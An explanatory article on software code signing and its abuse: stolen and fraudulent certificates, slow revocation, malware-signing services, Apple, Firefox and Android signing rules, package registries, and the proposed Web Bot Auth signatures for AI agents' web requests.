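Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature, comes closer to default distrust. It blocks unsigned files that lack a good reputation, and it checks all programs, not just downloads.

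Honest publishers can fail these checks by accident. Lawrence describes an Adobe installer that alarmed a Microsoft employee because Windows listed its publisher as unknown. Adobe had inserted different data into each copy, in padding that the signature did not cover. Windows normally accepts this, but the employee's computer had a stricter setting and treated the installer as unsigned. SmartScreen could not recognize the file by its hash either, because each copy had a different hash.

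### Stolen keys and false identities

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, included drivers with valid signatures. Its makers had signed them with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, including Realtek.

To measure how common such abuse was, Kim and colleagues started with about 1.05 million signed files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged. They removed adware and similar programs and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products classified as malicious. Of the 325 that remained, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

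The researchers then worked out how attackers had probably gained use of each certificate. If a certificate appeared on both harmless programs and malware, they usually inferred that someone had stolen the owner's key. If it appeared only on malware, they searched business directories for the company named in it. When the company was real but had no apparent connection to software, attackers had probably impersonated it.

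| Probable source | Certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key stolen from an honest publisher | 72 | 65% |
| Certificate obtained in a real company's name | 22 | 20% |
| Certificate obtained through a shell company | 5 | 5% |
| Malware on a developer's computer, added before signing | 3 | 3% |
| Unclear | 9 | 8% |

Eight publishers whose keys had been stolen answered the researchers' emails, and five had not known about the abuse. A domain owner can learn about forged mail from DMARC reports, but Authenticode has no similar system to tell publishers what others are signing in their names.

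The other 136 files had faulty signatures, many of them copied from unrelated programs. Windows could detect the mismatch, but some antivirus software did not. The researchers pasted copied signatures into known ransomware, and 34 antivirus products then missed at least one sample they had previously caught. Many antivirus products scan signed files less thoroughly to save time, and these 34 had apparently not checked that the signatures were valid.

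### The trade in certificates

Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, investigated where malware authors got their certificates. They searched 28 internet forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading sellers. One opened an online shop in August 2017. Over 104 days, the shop acquired a new certificate every two days on average and took in $16,150. Ordinary certificates generally sold for a few hundred dollars, while EV certificates, which still carried an instant good reputation, cost a few thousand.

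Sellers' advertisements and buyers' requests often mentioned getting past SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation check. The check made signing malware more expensive, but also gave criminals a reason to specialize in supplying certificates.

The researchers also extracted 1,163 certificates from 14,221 recent samples of signed malware. Of the certificates with timestamped samples, about 45% had signed malware within a month of being issued. If thieves stole keys at random times during a three-year certificate's life, only about 3% (1 ÷ 36) of thefts would fall in the first month. The quick use suggests that many of these certificates were obtained for malware from the start.

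Kozák and colleagues concluded that by 2017 the underground market had replaced theft as the leading source of certificates for signing malware. Their evidence was indirect, since they bought no certificates and could link only five certificates from their malware samples to the shop. An attacker can make a fraudulently obtained certificate look stolen by signing a few harmless programs with it, so the earlier study may have overestimated theft.

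*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities that had signed malware. The researchers could identify the type of abuse for only 536 of them, mainly from the reasons authorities gave for revoking certificates. Of these, 238 involved stolen keys and 298 involved stolen or invented identities, so neither method was clearly more common.

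Authorities often check applicants against company registers, whose reliability varies by country. They are also supposed to refuse applicants who have knowingly signed malware, but a small change of name may be enough to avoid refusal. Zhao and colleagues found applicants who had replaced a capital "I" with a lowercase "l" in their names or inserted invisible characters. After the authority Sectigo revoked two certificates that an attacker had used for malware, the attacker obtained 16 more from it under false identities.

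### A worked example of revocation

When an authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it has to choose the date from which the revocation takes effect. Let s be the time in a program's timestamp and r the effective date of revocation. Windows continues to trust the signature only if

```
s < r
```

Suppose a small publisher called Larkfield receives a certificate on January 10, 2020, that is valid for 39 months. A thief copies its private key that spring. Larkfield and the thief then both use the key, and in March 2021 an antivirus company discovers the second piece of malware. Nobody has yet found the first. The authority could choose any of these dates:

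| File and signing date | r = March 29, 2021 (discovery) | r = November 15, 2020 | r = June 20, 2020 | r = January 10, 2020 (issue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield version 1, March 4, 2020 | trusted | trusted | trusted | not trusted |
| Malware A, June 20, 2020 | trusted | trusted | not trusted | not trusted |
| Larkfield version 2, September 2, 2020 | trusted | trusted | not trusted | not trusted |
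| Malware B, November 15, 2020 | trusted | not trusted | not trusted | not trusted |
| Larkfield version 3, February 3, 2021 | trusted | not trusted | not trusted | not trusted |

If the authority revokes the certificate from the day of discovery, the signatures on both pieces of malware remain valid. Revoking from the day the thief signed malware B invalidates that file and Larkfield's version 3, but malware A remains valid. Revoking from June 20 would invalidate all the malware and preserve version 1, but the authority doesn't know about malware A, so it has no reason to choose that date. The only safe choice is to revoke from the date of issue, which invalidates everything Larkfield has signed with the certificate. Larkfield must then sign its programs again with a new certificate and get them to its customers.

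After Stuxnet, the revocation of Realtek's certificate took effect from the date on the malware's signature, so the signatures on legitimate programs that Realtek had signed after that date also became invalid.

If an impostor obtained the certificate and signed only malware with it, the certificate authority can revoke it from the date of issue without harming any honest publisher.

### Slow and faulty revocation

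Certificate authorities often revoke certificates late or set the wrong revocation date. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) monitored authorities' revocation lists from April to September 2017. For 254 revoked certificates that had signed malware, they measured the time between the malware's first detection and the revocation. The median was 38 days, but a few cases took years, which raised the mean to 171.4 days. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone reported the abuse, though some of the delay may have occurred before any report.

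Nobody has a complete list of the certificates used for malware, so the researchers estimated the total with a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one source records n₁ certificates, another records n₂, and p appear in both, the estimated total is

```
N = (n₁ × n₂) / p
```

For example, if Symantec has found 100 certificates, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal has found 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimate is 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400. Together the two have found only 160. In the actual data, the estimate averaged 2.74 times the number the two sources had found. The true total was probably even higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

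In 82.8% of the revocations studied in *The Broken Shield*, certificate authorities set the effective date later than the day the certificate was issued. This kept the signatures on some legitimate programs valid but risked doing the same for malware. The paper's detailed analysis counts 45 certificates whose effective dates were too late, which left 250 malicious files with valid signatures, but its summary gives these figures as 62 and 402. In the worst case, the date was 1,019 days too late.

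Even a correct revocation may not reach the user's computer. If Windows can't obtain the revocation information, it normally treats the certificate as still valid. This lets people run programs offline, but it also means that malware signed with a revoked certificate can still be trusted when the certificate authority's server is unavailable. The researchers found 13 revocation lists that were never available during their study and 788 certificates that contained no address for checking revocation.

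Zhao and colleagues' newer data show little improvement. Authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware, compared with 24% in *Certified Malware*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer study included files that only three antivirus products had flagged, some of which may be false alarms. Of the 1,354 revoked certificates whose dates the researchers could check, 322 (23.8%) had an effective revocation date too late to cover all the malware they had signed.

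Some certificates can no longer be revoked. Windows accepts a revocation list only if the authority signs it with the same intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once that intermediate certificate has expired, the authority may have destroyed its private key, as some security standards require. The authority then can't issue a revocation that Windows will accept, but the publisher's old signatures remain valid because they are timestamped. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of 9,725 abused but unrevoked certificates (39%) met the conditions.

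### Hardware keys and shorter lifetimes

Certificate authorities have tried to make key theft harder by requiring publishers to keep private keys on hardware such as USB tokens, which can sign a file without releasing the key. An industry standard announced in 2016 called for this, but Kim and colleagues found that only one of the ten largest authorities followed it. According to SignMyCode's *460 Day Code Signing Certificate Validity*, the industry moved keys from ordinary files to hardware about three years before the 2026 changes.

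Keeping its key on a token would have made Larkfield much safer from a thief who wanted to copy the key and use it elsewhere. But an intruder who controls a company's automated signing system can still submit malware to it, and the hardware will produce a valid signature. A token also doesn't stop an impostor, who can store a fraudulently obtained key on one.

The next change cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 39 months to 460 days on March 1, 2026, under the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025). Microsoft proposed the change to the forum, which sets rules for certificate authorities. Seven authorities voted for it and two abstained. One authority, SSL.com, explains in *Reminder* that shorter lifetimes give criminals less time to exploit a compromised certificate.

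Under the new limit, Larkfield's certificate would have expired in April 2021 instead of April 2023, so the thief would have had two fewer years to sign new malware. But the files in the table would still all have been signed with one certificate, and the authority would have faced the same choice of dates. Expiry would not have disabled the malware either, because its signatures were timestamped.

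The new limit will probably have even less effect on impostors. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of certificates obtained with stolen or invented identities already lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those used for harmless software. One-year certificates are cheaper, and impostors expect to lose them quickly. The rule therefore mostly affects honest publishers, who must renew more often and may have to rebuild some of their SmartScreen reputation each time. Lawrence advises them to keep the same identity details in the new certificate so they can rebuild it faster.

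Replacing certificates can also break programs that expect a particular one. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) warned that some applications could reject genuine Windows files after the company replaced a signing certificate due to expire in October 2026. Their developers had hard-coded the old certificate's name or a specific algorithm instead of using Windows to check whether the signature was valid.

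### Three-day certificates and Fox Tempest

Microsoft's Artifact Signing, formerly called Trusted Signing, uses certificates that last only 72 hours. For about $10 a month, a publisher whose identity Microsoft has checked can sign programs through this cloud service. The publisher needs no hardware token and has no private key on its own computers that a thief could copy.

Short lifetimes also make revocation less harmful. Suppose Larkfield had used this service, and an intruder had broken into its account to sign the two pieces of malware. The releases and the malware were signed months apart, so each file would have had a different certificate. Microsoft could have revoked the two certificates used for malware, effective from their dates of issue, and left all three versions of Larkfield's program valid.

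But the service still depends on the identity check. From May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest used Artifact Signing to sign other criminals' malware for a fee. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group very likely passed the check with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group set up hundreds of accounts and created more than a thousand certificates. Customers uploaded malicious files to a website and received signed copies.

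One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, had Fox Tempest sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams and bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for the real program. Anyone who ran a fake installer gave the attackers remote access to their computer, and in some cases the attackers then installed ransomware.

The 72-hour limit did little to protect these victims. Techzine noted, when reporting earlier abuse of the same service, that a program signed with a three-day certificate remains valid after the certificate expires, until someone revokes the certificate. Account holders who have passed the identity check can also keep getting new certificates, so Microsoft had to find and close the fraudulent accounts as well as revoke the certificates. Zhao and colleagues had found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company might be very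 effective at preventing it, but their data ended in October 2024, before Fox Tempest started.

Microsoft revoked more than a thousand of Fox Tempest's certificates and seized the group's website in May 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says it also strengthened its identity checks. Customers had been paying thousands of dollars for the service, compared with a few hundred for an ordinary certificate on the underground market in 2017. The higher price may mean that signing malware has become harder, although Fox Tempest sold a complete service, not just a certificate. Ransomware groups could evidently afford it. After Microsoft began closing accounts, Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another company's signing service.

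## Platforms that refuse unsigned software: Apple, Firefox and Android

Windows usually lets a user run an unknown program after a warning, but software for Macs, the Firefox browser and Android phones now normally needs some form of approval from Apple, Mozilla or Google respectively. Most developers have complied because each company writes the rule and controls the software that enforces it. That control also means a mistake at one company can disable legitimate software for millions of people, as happened to Firefox users in May 2019.

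### Apple: a signature, then a scan

Apple introduced Gatekeeper in 2012. By default, it let Mac users open a downloaded program only if the program came from Apple's store or was signed by a developer Apple had identified. Apple is the certificate authority, and developers generally pay it $99 a year. Users could still open an unsigned program by Control-clicking it, or turn off the check in the settings.

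Apple later added notarization, an automated scan for malware. It required the scan for new developers' programs from April 2019 and for most other newly built programs from that October, though it relaxed some technical conditions until February 2020. Suppose Larkfield, the publisher in the earlier example, sells a Mac program on its own website:

1. Larkfield signs the program with a key that Apple has certified and uploads it to Apple.
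2. Apple's system scans it for malicious code and signing errors, usually within minutes, and issues a "ticket" for that exact version.
3. Larkfield attaches the ticket to the program. If it doesn't, the user's Mac can look the ticket up online.
4. When a user first opens the downloaded program, Gatekeeper checks the signature and the ticket, and whether Apple has revoked either.

The scan can miss malware. In August 2020, Peter Dantini, a college student, found a website that offered a fake Adobe Flash installer, and the security researcher Patrick Wardle confirmed that Apple had notarized it. Apple revoked the developer's certificate on August 28. Two days later the same site was serving new copies, which Apple had also notarized. In December 2025, the security company Jamf described a notarized Mac program that fetched its malicious code from a server after the user opened it, so Apple's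 scanner could examine only the harmless-looking part the developer had uploaded.

Apple has also made its check harder to override. In 2016 it removed the Mac setting for allowing all programs, and in 2024 it removed the Control-click shortcut for opening a program that Apple has not notarized. Users must now approve such a program in the privacy and security settings. Malware authors had been telling victims to use the shortcut. Many now tell them to open the Mac's Terminal program and paste in a command that can download and run a file without triggering Gatekeeper.

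Gatekeeper's reliance on Apple's servers has also delayed legitimate software. On November 12, 2020, the server that Macs used to check for revoked certificates slowed down, and programs on many Macs took minutes to open. Macs were designed to skip the check if they couldn't reach the server, but they could reach it, so they waited for it to respond.

### Firefox: one certificate behind 15,000 add-ons

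Add-ons are small programs that extend a browser, for example by blocking advertisements. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began requiring add-ons to be signed in 2015, after what Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) calls serious problems with malicious add-ons. From 2016, standard releases of Firefox had no setting to turn off the signature check.

Mozilla signs Firefox add-ons itself, using a chain of three certificates. Firefox comes with a root certificate, whose private key Mozilla stores offline. Every few years Mozilla uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate. For each add-on, it creates a separate certificate, signs it with the intermediate certificate's key, and uses it to sign the add-on. Almost all of the more than 15,000 add-ons therefore depended on a single intermediate certificate, which expired on the evening of Friday, May 3, 2019,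 California time.

Mozilla's accounts differ by an hour on when the certificate expired. One says just after 1 AM UTC on May 4 (6 PM Pacific time), while Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* says midnight UTC. The earlier time fits better with the order of events, because users reported the fault on social media before Mozilla noticed it at around 6 PM Pacific time.

| Pacific time | Since 6 PM Friday | Event |
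|---|---|---|
| Friday, May 3, about 6 PM | – | Mozilla learns of the failure, assembles a team and stops signing new add-ons |
| About midnight | about 6 hours | A first fix postpones the signature check for users whose add-ons still work |
| Saturday, 2:44 AM | under 9 hours | Mozilla starts sending out a new certificate |
| Saturday, about 9 AM to 3 PM | 15 to 21 hours | Most users have received it |
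| Sunday, 2:20 PM | 44 hours | Firefox 66.0.4 brings the repair to many of the users the first fixes missed |
| May 24 | three weeks | Mozilla releases its last fix, for older versions |

Add-ons failed at different times for different users, because each copy of Firefox checked them about once every 24 hours on its own schedule. If those checks were spread evenly over the day, about a quarter of users with add-ons (6 of 24 hours) would have lost them before the first fix was available. Mooney estimates that 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons, so this would be at least a tenth of all users.

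Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long, and users would have had to update many of them by hand. So Mozilla created a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, but with later dates. Because the key was the same, the existing signatures on the add-ons' certificates also matched the new certificate. Once Firefox had the new certificate, it could build a valid chain to the root without any change to the add-ons.

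An engineer first had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key. The team then made a few certificates that weren't quite right, and each took an hour or two to test. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, say that Mozilla had already generated a replacement before the expiry, but they don't explain why the team couldn't use it. It may have had a different key, which would have worked for signing new add-ons but not for repairing old ones.

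Mozilla delivered the certificate through a system built for research studies, because Firefox checked that system for updates every six hours and the usual alternative only every twelve. This left out Android users and anyone who had turned off studies or usage reporting. Some people turned reporting on to get the fix, which sent Mozilla data it did not want. Mozilla later deleted a week's worth of data for all desktop users. Some users also lost data stored by their add-ons. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), it released eight versions of the repair add-on and six updates to Firefox over the following weeks, partly to fix defects in earlier, rushed fixes.

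Mozilla had known the expiry date for two years. Saint-Andre and Miller found that the team responsible for signing believed Firefox ignored certificate dates. Firefox did ignore the dates on certificates for individual add-ons, because Mozilla had turned off that check after a previous outage, but it still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. No one had tested the browser with its clock set to a future date.

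Timestamps prevent this kind of failure on Windows, but Firefox compared the certificate's dates with the current date, so it rejected unchanged add-ons that had been safe the day before.

The mouse and keyboard maker Logitech had a similar failure in January 2026. One of its certificates expired, and its Logi Options+ and G HUB programs would no longer start on Macs. Logitech said the programs had used the certificate to secure communication between their own components, so the failure was in Logitech's software rather than in Gatekeeper. Users lost their customized button and scrolling settings until they installed a fix. They had to find it themselves because the built-in updater had also stopped working, whereas Mozilla had a separate way to reach most of its users.

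### Android: from signed apps to registered developers

Android has always required a signature on every app, but developers could create their own keys without telling anyone who they were. The signature let a phone confirm that an update came from the same developer as the original app.

Google announced in August 2025 that it would require developers to identify themselves as well. From September 2026, certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would install only apps registered by verified developers (Google, 2025). Certified devices, which Google has approved to come with its apps, include most Android phones outside China.

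The rule that took effect on September 30, 2026, was narrower. Its first phase covers only apps from seven stores in those four countries: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). Apps from websites and independent stores appear to be outside this phase. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google will start extending the rule to other countries in January 2027, first for the same seven stores and then, over several months, for every source of apps.

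Google also created three exceptions:

- Developers can install unregistered apps from a connected computer with a tool called Android Debug Bridge.
- Students and hobbyists can open a limited account, without paying a fee or showing government identification, and share apps with a small number of devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google has raised the limit from 20 devices to 50.
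- Other users can go through an "advanced flow". They turn on a setting meant for developers, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The one-day wait is aimed at scammers who stay on the phone with a victim and talk them through installing a malicious app. It gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone for advice. It also inconveniences people who know what they are doing. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll of Android Authority's readers in which 82% called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open. However, Android Authority is a site for enthusiasts, and its readers are more likely than most people to install apps this way.

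### How much malware registration could stop

Google's main argument is that apps from outside its store are much more dangerous. In 2025 it said it had found more than 50 times as much malware from these sources as on Google Play, and daily.dev reports a later Google figure of 90 times. The ratio does not show how common malware is in either place. If one in 100,000 installations from Google Play were malicious, only 90 in 100,000 from elsewhere would be. The figure also groups careful independent stores with websites set up to defraud people.

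Registration is meant to make it harder for someone whose malware Google has caught to come back under a new name. How well this works depends on the identity check, and criminals have repeatedly passed similar checks to get Windows certificates. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, points out that malicious apps have turned up again and again in Google Play itself, and that Android's Play Protect service can already detect and remove them, as heise's *F-Droid* reports.

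### What F-Droid and other critics object to

F-Droid distributes apps written by volunteers, and Google wants a verified developer to register each app's identifier and signing key. F-Droid says it cannot take over the identities of other people's apps or force their authors to register. According to Android Authority, F-Droid warned that the rule would end the project in its present form. Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores, but the guide does not help when an author refuses to register or has stopped maintaining an app. F-Droid was still operating in September 2026, when it announced its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

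Other critics object to Google's control over apps it doesn't distribute. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, notes that developers must accept Google's terms and usually pay a fee and provide identification, even if they never use Google's store. It also says that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, an app Google can update at any time, so Google could restrict or remove the exception without changing Android itself. The campaign overstates the rule by saying that all apps from unregistered developers will be blocked, since there are exceptions, though users have no guarantee that Google will keep them.

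EFF, a digital rights group, suspects a commercial motive. Google announced the rule while fighting a court order that told it to stop penalizing developers who use competing app stores, and EFF argues that registration could give Google a new way to protect its monopoly. LineageOS, a project that makes a version of Android without Google's services, says that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is also a convenient side effect for Google (article quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*).

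According to Google, registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installations worldwide. The new rule may therefore block very few installations, but the percentage is a poor measure of how many developers the rule excludes, since a thousand apps with fifty users each would barely change the total.

### Open registries, where signing stayed optional

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made components downloaded from public registries. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Maven Central (for Java), PyPI (for Python), Docker Hub and Hugging Face. Maven Central requires signatures, and more than 90% of its files were signed. Signing was optional on the other three, and the share was below 2% on each.

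The researchers also found that news of attacks through tampered packages and new security standards had little effect on how much people signed, but changes in a registry's own rules did have an effect. Requiring signatures increased their number but did not guarantee that they were usable. Maven's publishers managed their own keys, and a verifier sometimes could not find the public key or found that it had expired. Signatures were better where the registry supplied a dedicated signing tool.

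PyPI shows that optional signatures can be of little use. For many years it accepted signatures made with PGP, an old encryption program, but Python's standard installer did not check them. When PyPI dropped PGP in May 2023, its administrator Donald Stufft reported that only 36% of the keys used over the previous three years could be meaningfully verified. Signatures made with those keys in that time covered at most 0.3% of files.

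PyPI started again in November 2024 with attestations, which are signed statements of where a package was built. Publishers who use a supported build service, such as GitHub's, get them automatically and have no long-term key to lose. According to PyPI's review of 2025, 17% of that year's uploads had attestations. This is a large improvement on PGP, and PyPI achieved it without requiring attestations, but an installer that refused packages without them would still be unusable.

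The JavaScript registry, npm, signs every package itself. Its signature proves that the package came from npm, but not that the usual author published it. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of hundreds of packages, and npm signed them like any others. The registry also offers signed statements about where a package was built, but publishers do not have to provide them.

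### Why the platforms could insist

| | Who checks | How developers get approval | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | Gatekeeper, on the user's computer | Upload to Apple's scanner | The Mac blocks the program until the user changes a setting |
| Firefox | The browser | Mozilla signs the add-on | Standard releases won't load it |
| Android (from 2027) | Google's service on the phone | Google Play registers most apps automatically | The phone blocks the app unless an exception applies |
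| Maven Central | The registry, at upload | The publisher signs with its own key | The registry refuses the file |
| PyPI | Few installers | Some build services sign automatically | The package installs normally |

On a Mac, in Firefox or on a certified Android phone, one company's software controls what runs, so a developer has one set of requirements and a clear reason to meet them. A Python package, by contrast, may reach users through several installers and company mirrors. Publishers and the makers of that software can each wait for the other to act first, as email senders and receivers did before Google and Yahoo set rules for bulk senders.

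Maven Central could require signatures at upload, but it did not control the build tools that programmers use to download packages, and those tools generally ignored the signatures by default. Faulty signatures therefore caused few complaints, and publishers had little reason to fix them. By contrast, a faulty certificate in Firefox caused an uproar within hours.

The platforms also handled much of the signing and registration for developers. Mozilla signs add-ons itself, and according to Google's *Android developer verification*, Google Play automatically registers 99% of its apps. Google had opened verification to all developers six months before the first refusals, so by then few users stood to lose an app they wanted. Likewise, PyPI's attestations spread much faster than PGP signatures because a publisher on a supported service has almost nothing to do.

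A registry with enough automatic signing could eventually require signatures on new uploads, as Maven Central does, and exempt old packages. But registries such as PyPI depend heavily on volunteers, who can stop publishing if the rules become too burdensome. Apple and Google can impose more work on developers because they control access to customers the developers can't easily reach any other way.

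## Web Bot Auth: signatures on AI agents' web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing the requests that programs send to websites, so that a site can recognize an agent it has dealt with before. Signing and checking are both voluntary. Apple can stop a Mac from opening an unsigned program, but no company has that kind of control over the programs that visit websites. Any program can request a page, and each site decides whether to answer.

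*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the version of Web Bot Auth that an IETF working group adopted as a draft in September 2026. The design resembles DKIM more than Windows code signing, because the signer publishes its public key on its own domain and needs no publisher's certificate. The signer can identify itself to a site it has never contacted. Older ways of identifying a program work badly when the operator and the site have no prior arrangement. Anyone can copy a user-agent string. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, whose IP addresses pass from one customer to another, and a dedicated block of addresses is expensive. An operator could agree on a password with a few websites, but not with millions.

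### A signed request

Suppose Fern & Pine sells the $129 coffee grinder from the earlier example, and a company called Errandly operates the user's agent. To put the grinder in the cart, the agent sends this request, with the long values cut short:

```
POST /cart HTTP/1.1
Host: fernandpine.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://errandly.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
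  created=1796472000;expires=1796475600;
  keyid="poqkLGi...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mV4tQz8...:

item=grinder-129&quantity=1
```

Three of the headers belong to the protocol:

- Signature-Agent gives the web address where Errandly publishes its public keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the time it was made and the time it expires.
- Signature contains the signature itself.

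The two times, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, are noon on December 5, 2026, Universal Time, and one hour later. Meunier and Major recommend a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The keyid value is a digest of the public key, and the tag marks the signature as one for Web Bot Auth.

Every signature must cover the site's domain or the full web address, along with the signer's entry in Signature-Agent and the values in Signature-Input. The agent writes these out as text and signs the text with Errandly's private key:

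```
"@authority": fernandpine.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://errandly.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796472000;expires=1796475600;
  keyid="poqkLGi...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

Errandly lists its public keys in a file called a key directory, normally at a fixed path on its domain that begins with "/.well-known/". The verifier may be Fern & Pine's own server or a company such as Cloudflare that filters the shop's traffic. It takes these steps:

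1. It reads the three headers, and may return an error if they are malformed.
2. It checks the tag and the expiry time.
3. It looks for a key with this keyid that it has already stored for errandly.example. If it has none, it can fetch Errandly's key directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from that domain.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.
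5. It classes the request as verified, invalid or, if it could not get the key, unverified. The site then decides what to do.

The verifier must store each key together with the address that published it. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at freshpost.example, and Fern & Pine's server files it under the keyid alone. The fraudster then signs a request with that key but names errandly.example in Signature-Agent. The server finds the key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to Errandly. Errandly could not detect or prevent this, because the server never fetches Errandly's directory.

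The sender also chooses the address that the verifier fetches, so an attacker could direct the verifier to an enormous file or to a machine inside its own network. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to limit the size and duration of each fetch and to block internal addresses. SPF's limit on DNS lookups has a similar purpose.

### Reusing a signature on the same site

The text that Errandly's agent signed contains fernandpine.example but not the path /cart, the method POST or the quantity. Anyone who obtains the headers can attach them to a different request to Fern & Pine, and the signature stays valid until 1 PM. Encryption hides the headers from most outsiders, but someone with access to the site's logs or to a server that relays the request might be able to copy them.

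An agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request. It can cover the body by adding a header with the body's digest and signing that header, much as DKIM does with its bh= tag.

| Request sent with the copied signature before 1 PM | Signature covers the domain only | Domain, method and path | Domain, method, path and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request again | valid | valid | valid |
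| /cart with a quantity of 40 | valid | valid | invalid |
| A request to /checkout | valid | invalid | invalid |
| A request to another shop | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Even the most complete signature does not stop someone from sending the same request again. A site can detect repeats by requiring a nonce, a value that the signer uses only once, and remembering the values it has seen. Meunier and Major leave this to each site. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and instead advises signers to make signatures expire after about a minute. That would give a copier about a minute instead of the hour in the example, but a program can send many requests in that time.

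DKIM signatures can be replayed too, but a replayed email normally has the same body that its sender signed. If a web request's signature covers only the domain, someone who copies it can attach it to any request to that site until it expires. The shop can then mistake that person's traffic for Errandly's and may blame Errandly for whatever they do. The copied signature doesn't log them in to the user's account, which needs separate credentials.

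Meunier and Major require agents to sign so little of each request partly because most automated requests just fetch a page and have no body. Signing the body would also force agents to hold data in memory that they could otherwise send as they produced it. And servers along the way sometimes reorder parts of a web address, which breaks a signature over the full address, much as a mailing list's footer breaks a DKIM signature. These reasons are good for a crawler but much weaker for an agent placing an order, because the path and body contain most of what the shop needs to check.

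### What a valid signature leaves open

If the check succeeds, Fern & Pine knows that someone with a key published at errandly.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major point out that this does not identify the company or person behind the agent, rule out harmful behavior or prove that anyone had permission to make the request.

The verifier learns only a web address, which does not reveal who operates the agent. The owner of errandly.example could be an honest company, a fraudster who registered the domain yesterday, or a firm that runs agents for thousands of other businesses. Nobody has checked the owner's identity the way a certificate authority checks a Windows publisher's. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest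 operators who want sites to recognize them.

Browserbase, which provides remote browsers for other companies' agents, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. But a site can't tell from the signature whether Browserbase screens its customers carefully. The site would have to judge Browserbase by experience, as mail receivers had to judge the forwarders that signed ARC statements.

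A remote browser also adds another party to the request. The agent's operator and the browser company can both sign the request, and the browser company's signature can cover the operator's. A site can then confirm that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the operator's signature, but it can't confirm that the operator asked the company to forward it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

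### Stolen keys, failed lookups and missing signatures

The protocol has no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies Errandly's private key, Errandly can only remove the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. Verifiers store copies of the directory to avoid fetching it for every request, and Errandly can't make them refresh early. Suppose Errandly lets verifiers keep a copy for 24 hours. If a shop fetched one at 11:55 AM and Errandly removed the key at noon, the shop could keep accepting the thief's requests until 11:55 the next morning. Short signature lifetimes limit the reuse of copied signatures, but a thief who has the key can sign new requests with new dates.

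Withdrawing a Web Bot Auth key is less disruptive than revoking a Windows code-signing certificate, which can disable legitimate software. A site checks each web request once, when it arrives, so removing the key later does not undo earlier purchases.

A verifier must also distinguish a removed key from a directory that is temporarily offline. If the directory loads without the key, the verifier stops accepting that key, but if the directory fails to load, the verifier must not discard its stored keys. Otherwise a short outage at Errandly could make all its agents' signatures fail at once, much as one expired certificate disabled almost all of Firefox's add-ons. A verifier with no stored key cannot attribute the request to Errandly, but Meunier and Major stress that a failed lookup is not evidence against the signer.

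Most web requests have no signature, so a site can't infer anything from a missing one, not even whether the sender is a person or a program. Meunier and Major don't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and they give no grounds for doing so. Each site decides whether and when to answer an unsigned request with an error that asks for a signature. DMARC likewise does not count a missing record as a failure.

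### Adoption

Companies started using Web Bot Auth more than a year before the working group adopted a draft. Rijo gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | Cloudflare publishes the proposal |
| July 1, 2025 | Cloudflare starts using signatures in its program for verified bots |
| August 28, 2025 | Cloudflare adds a category for signed agents |
| October 23, 2025 | The IETF approves the working group's charter |
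| May 4, 2026 | Google publishes guidance on checking its experimental signatures |
| September 1, 2026 | The working group adopts the draft |

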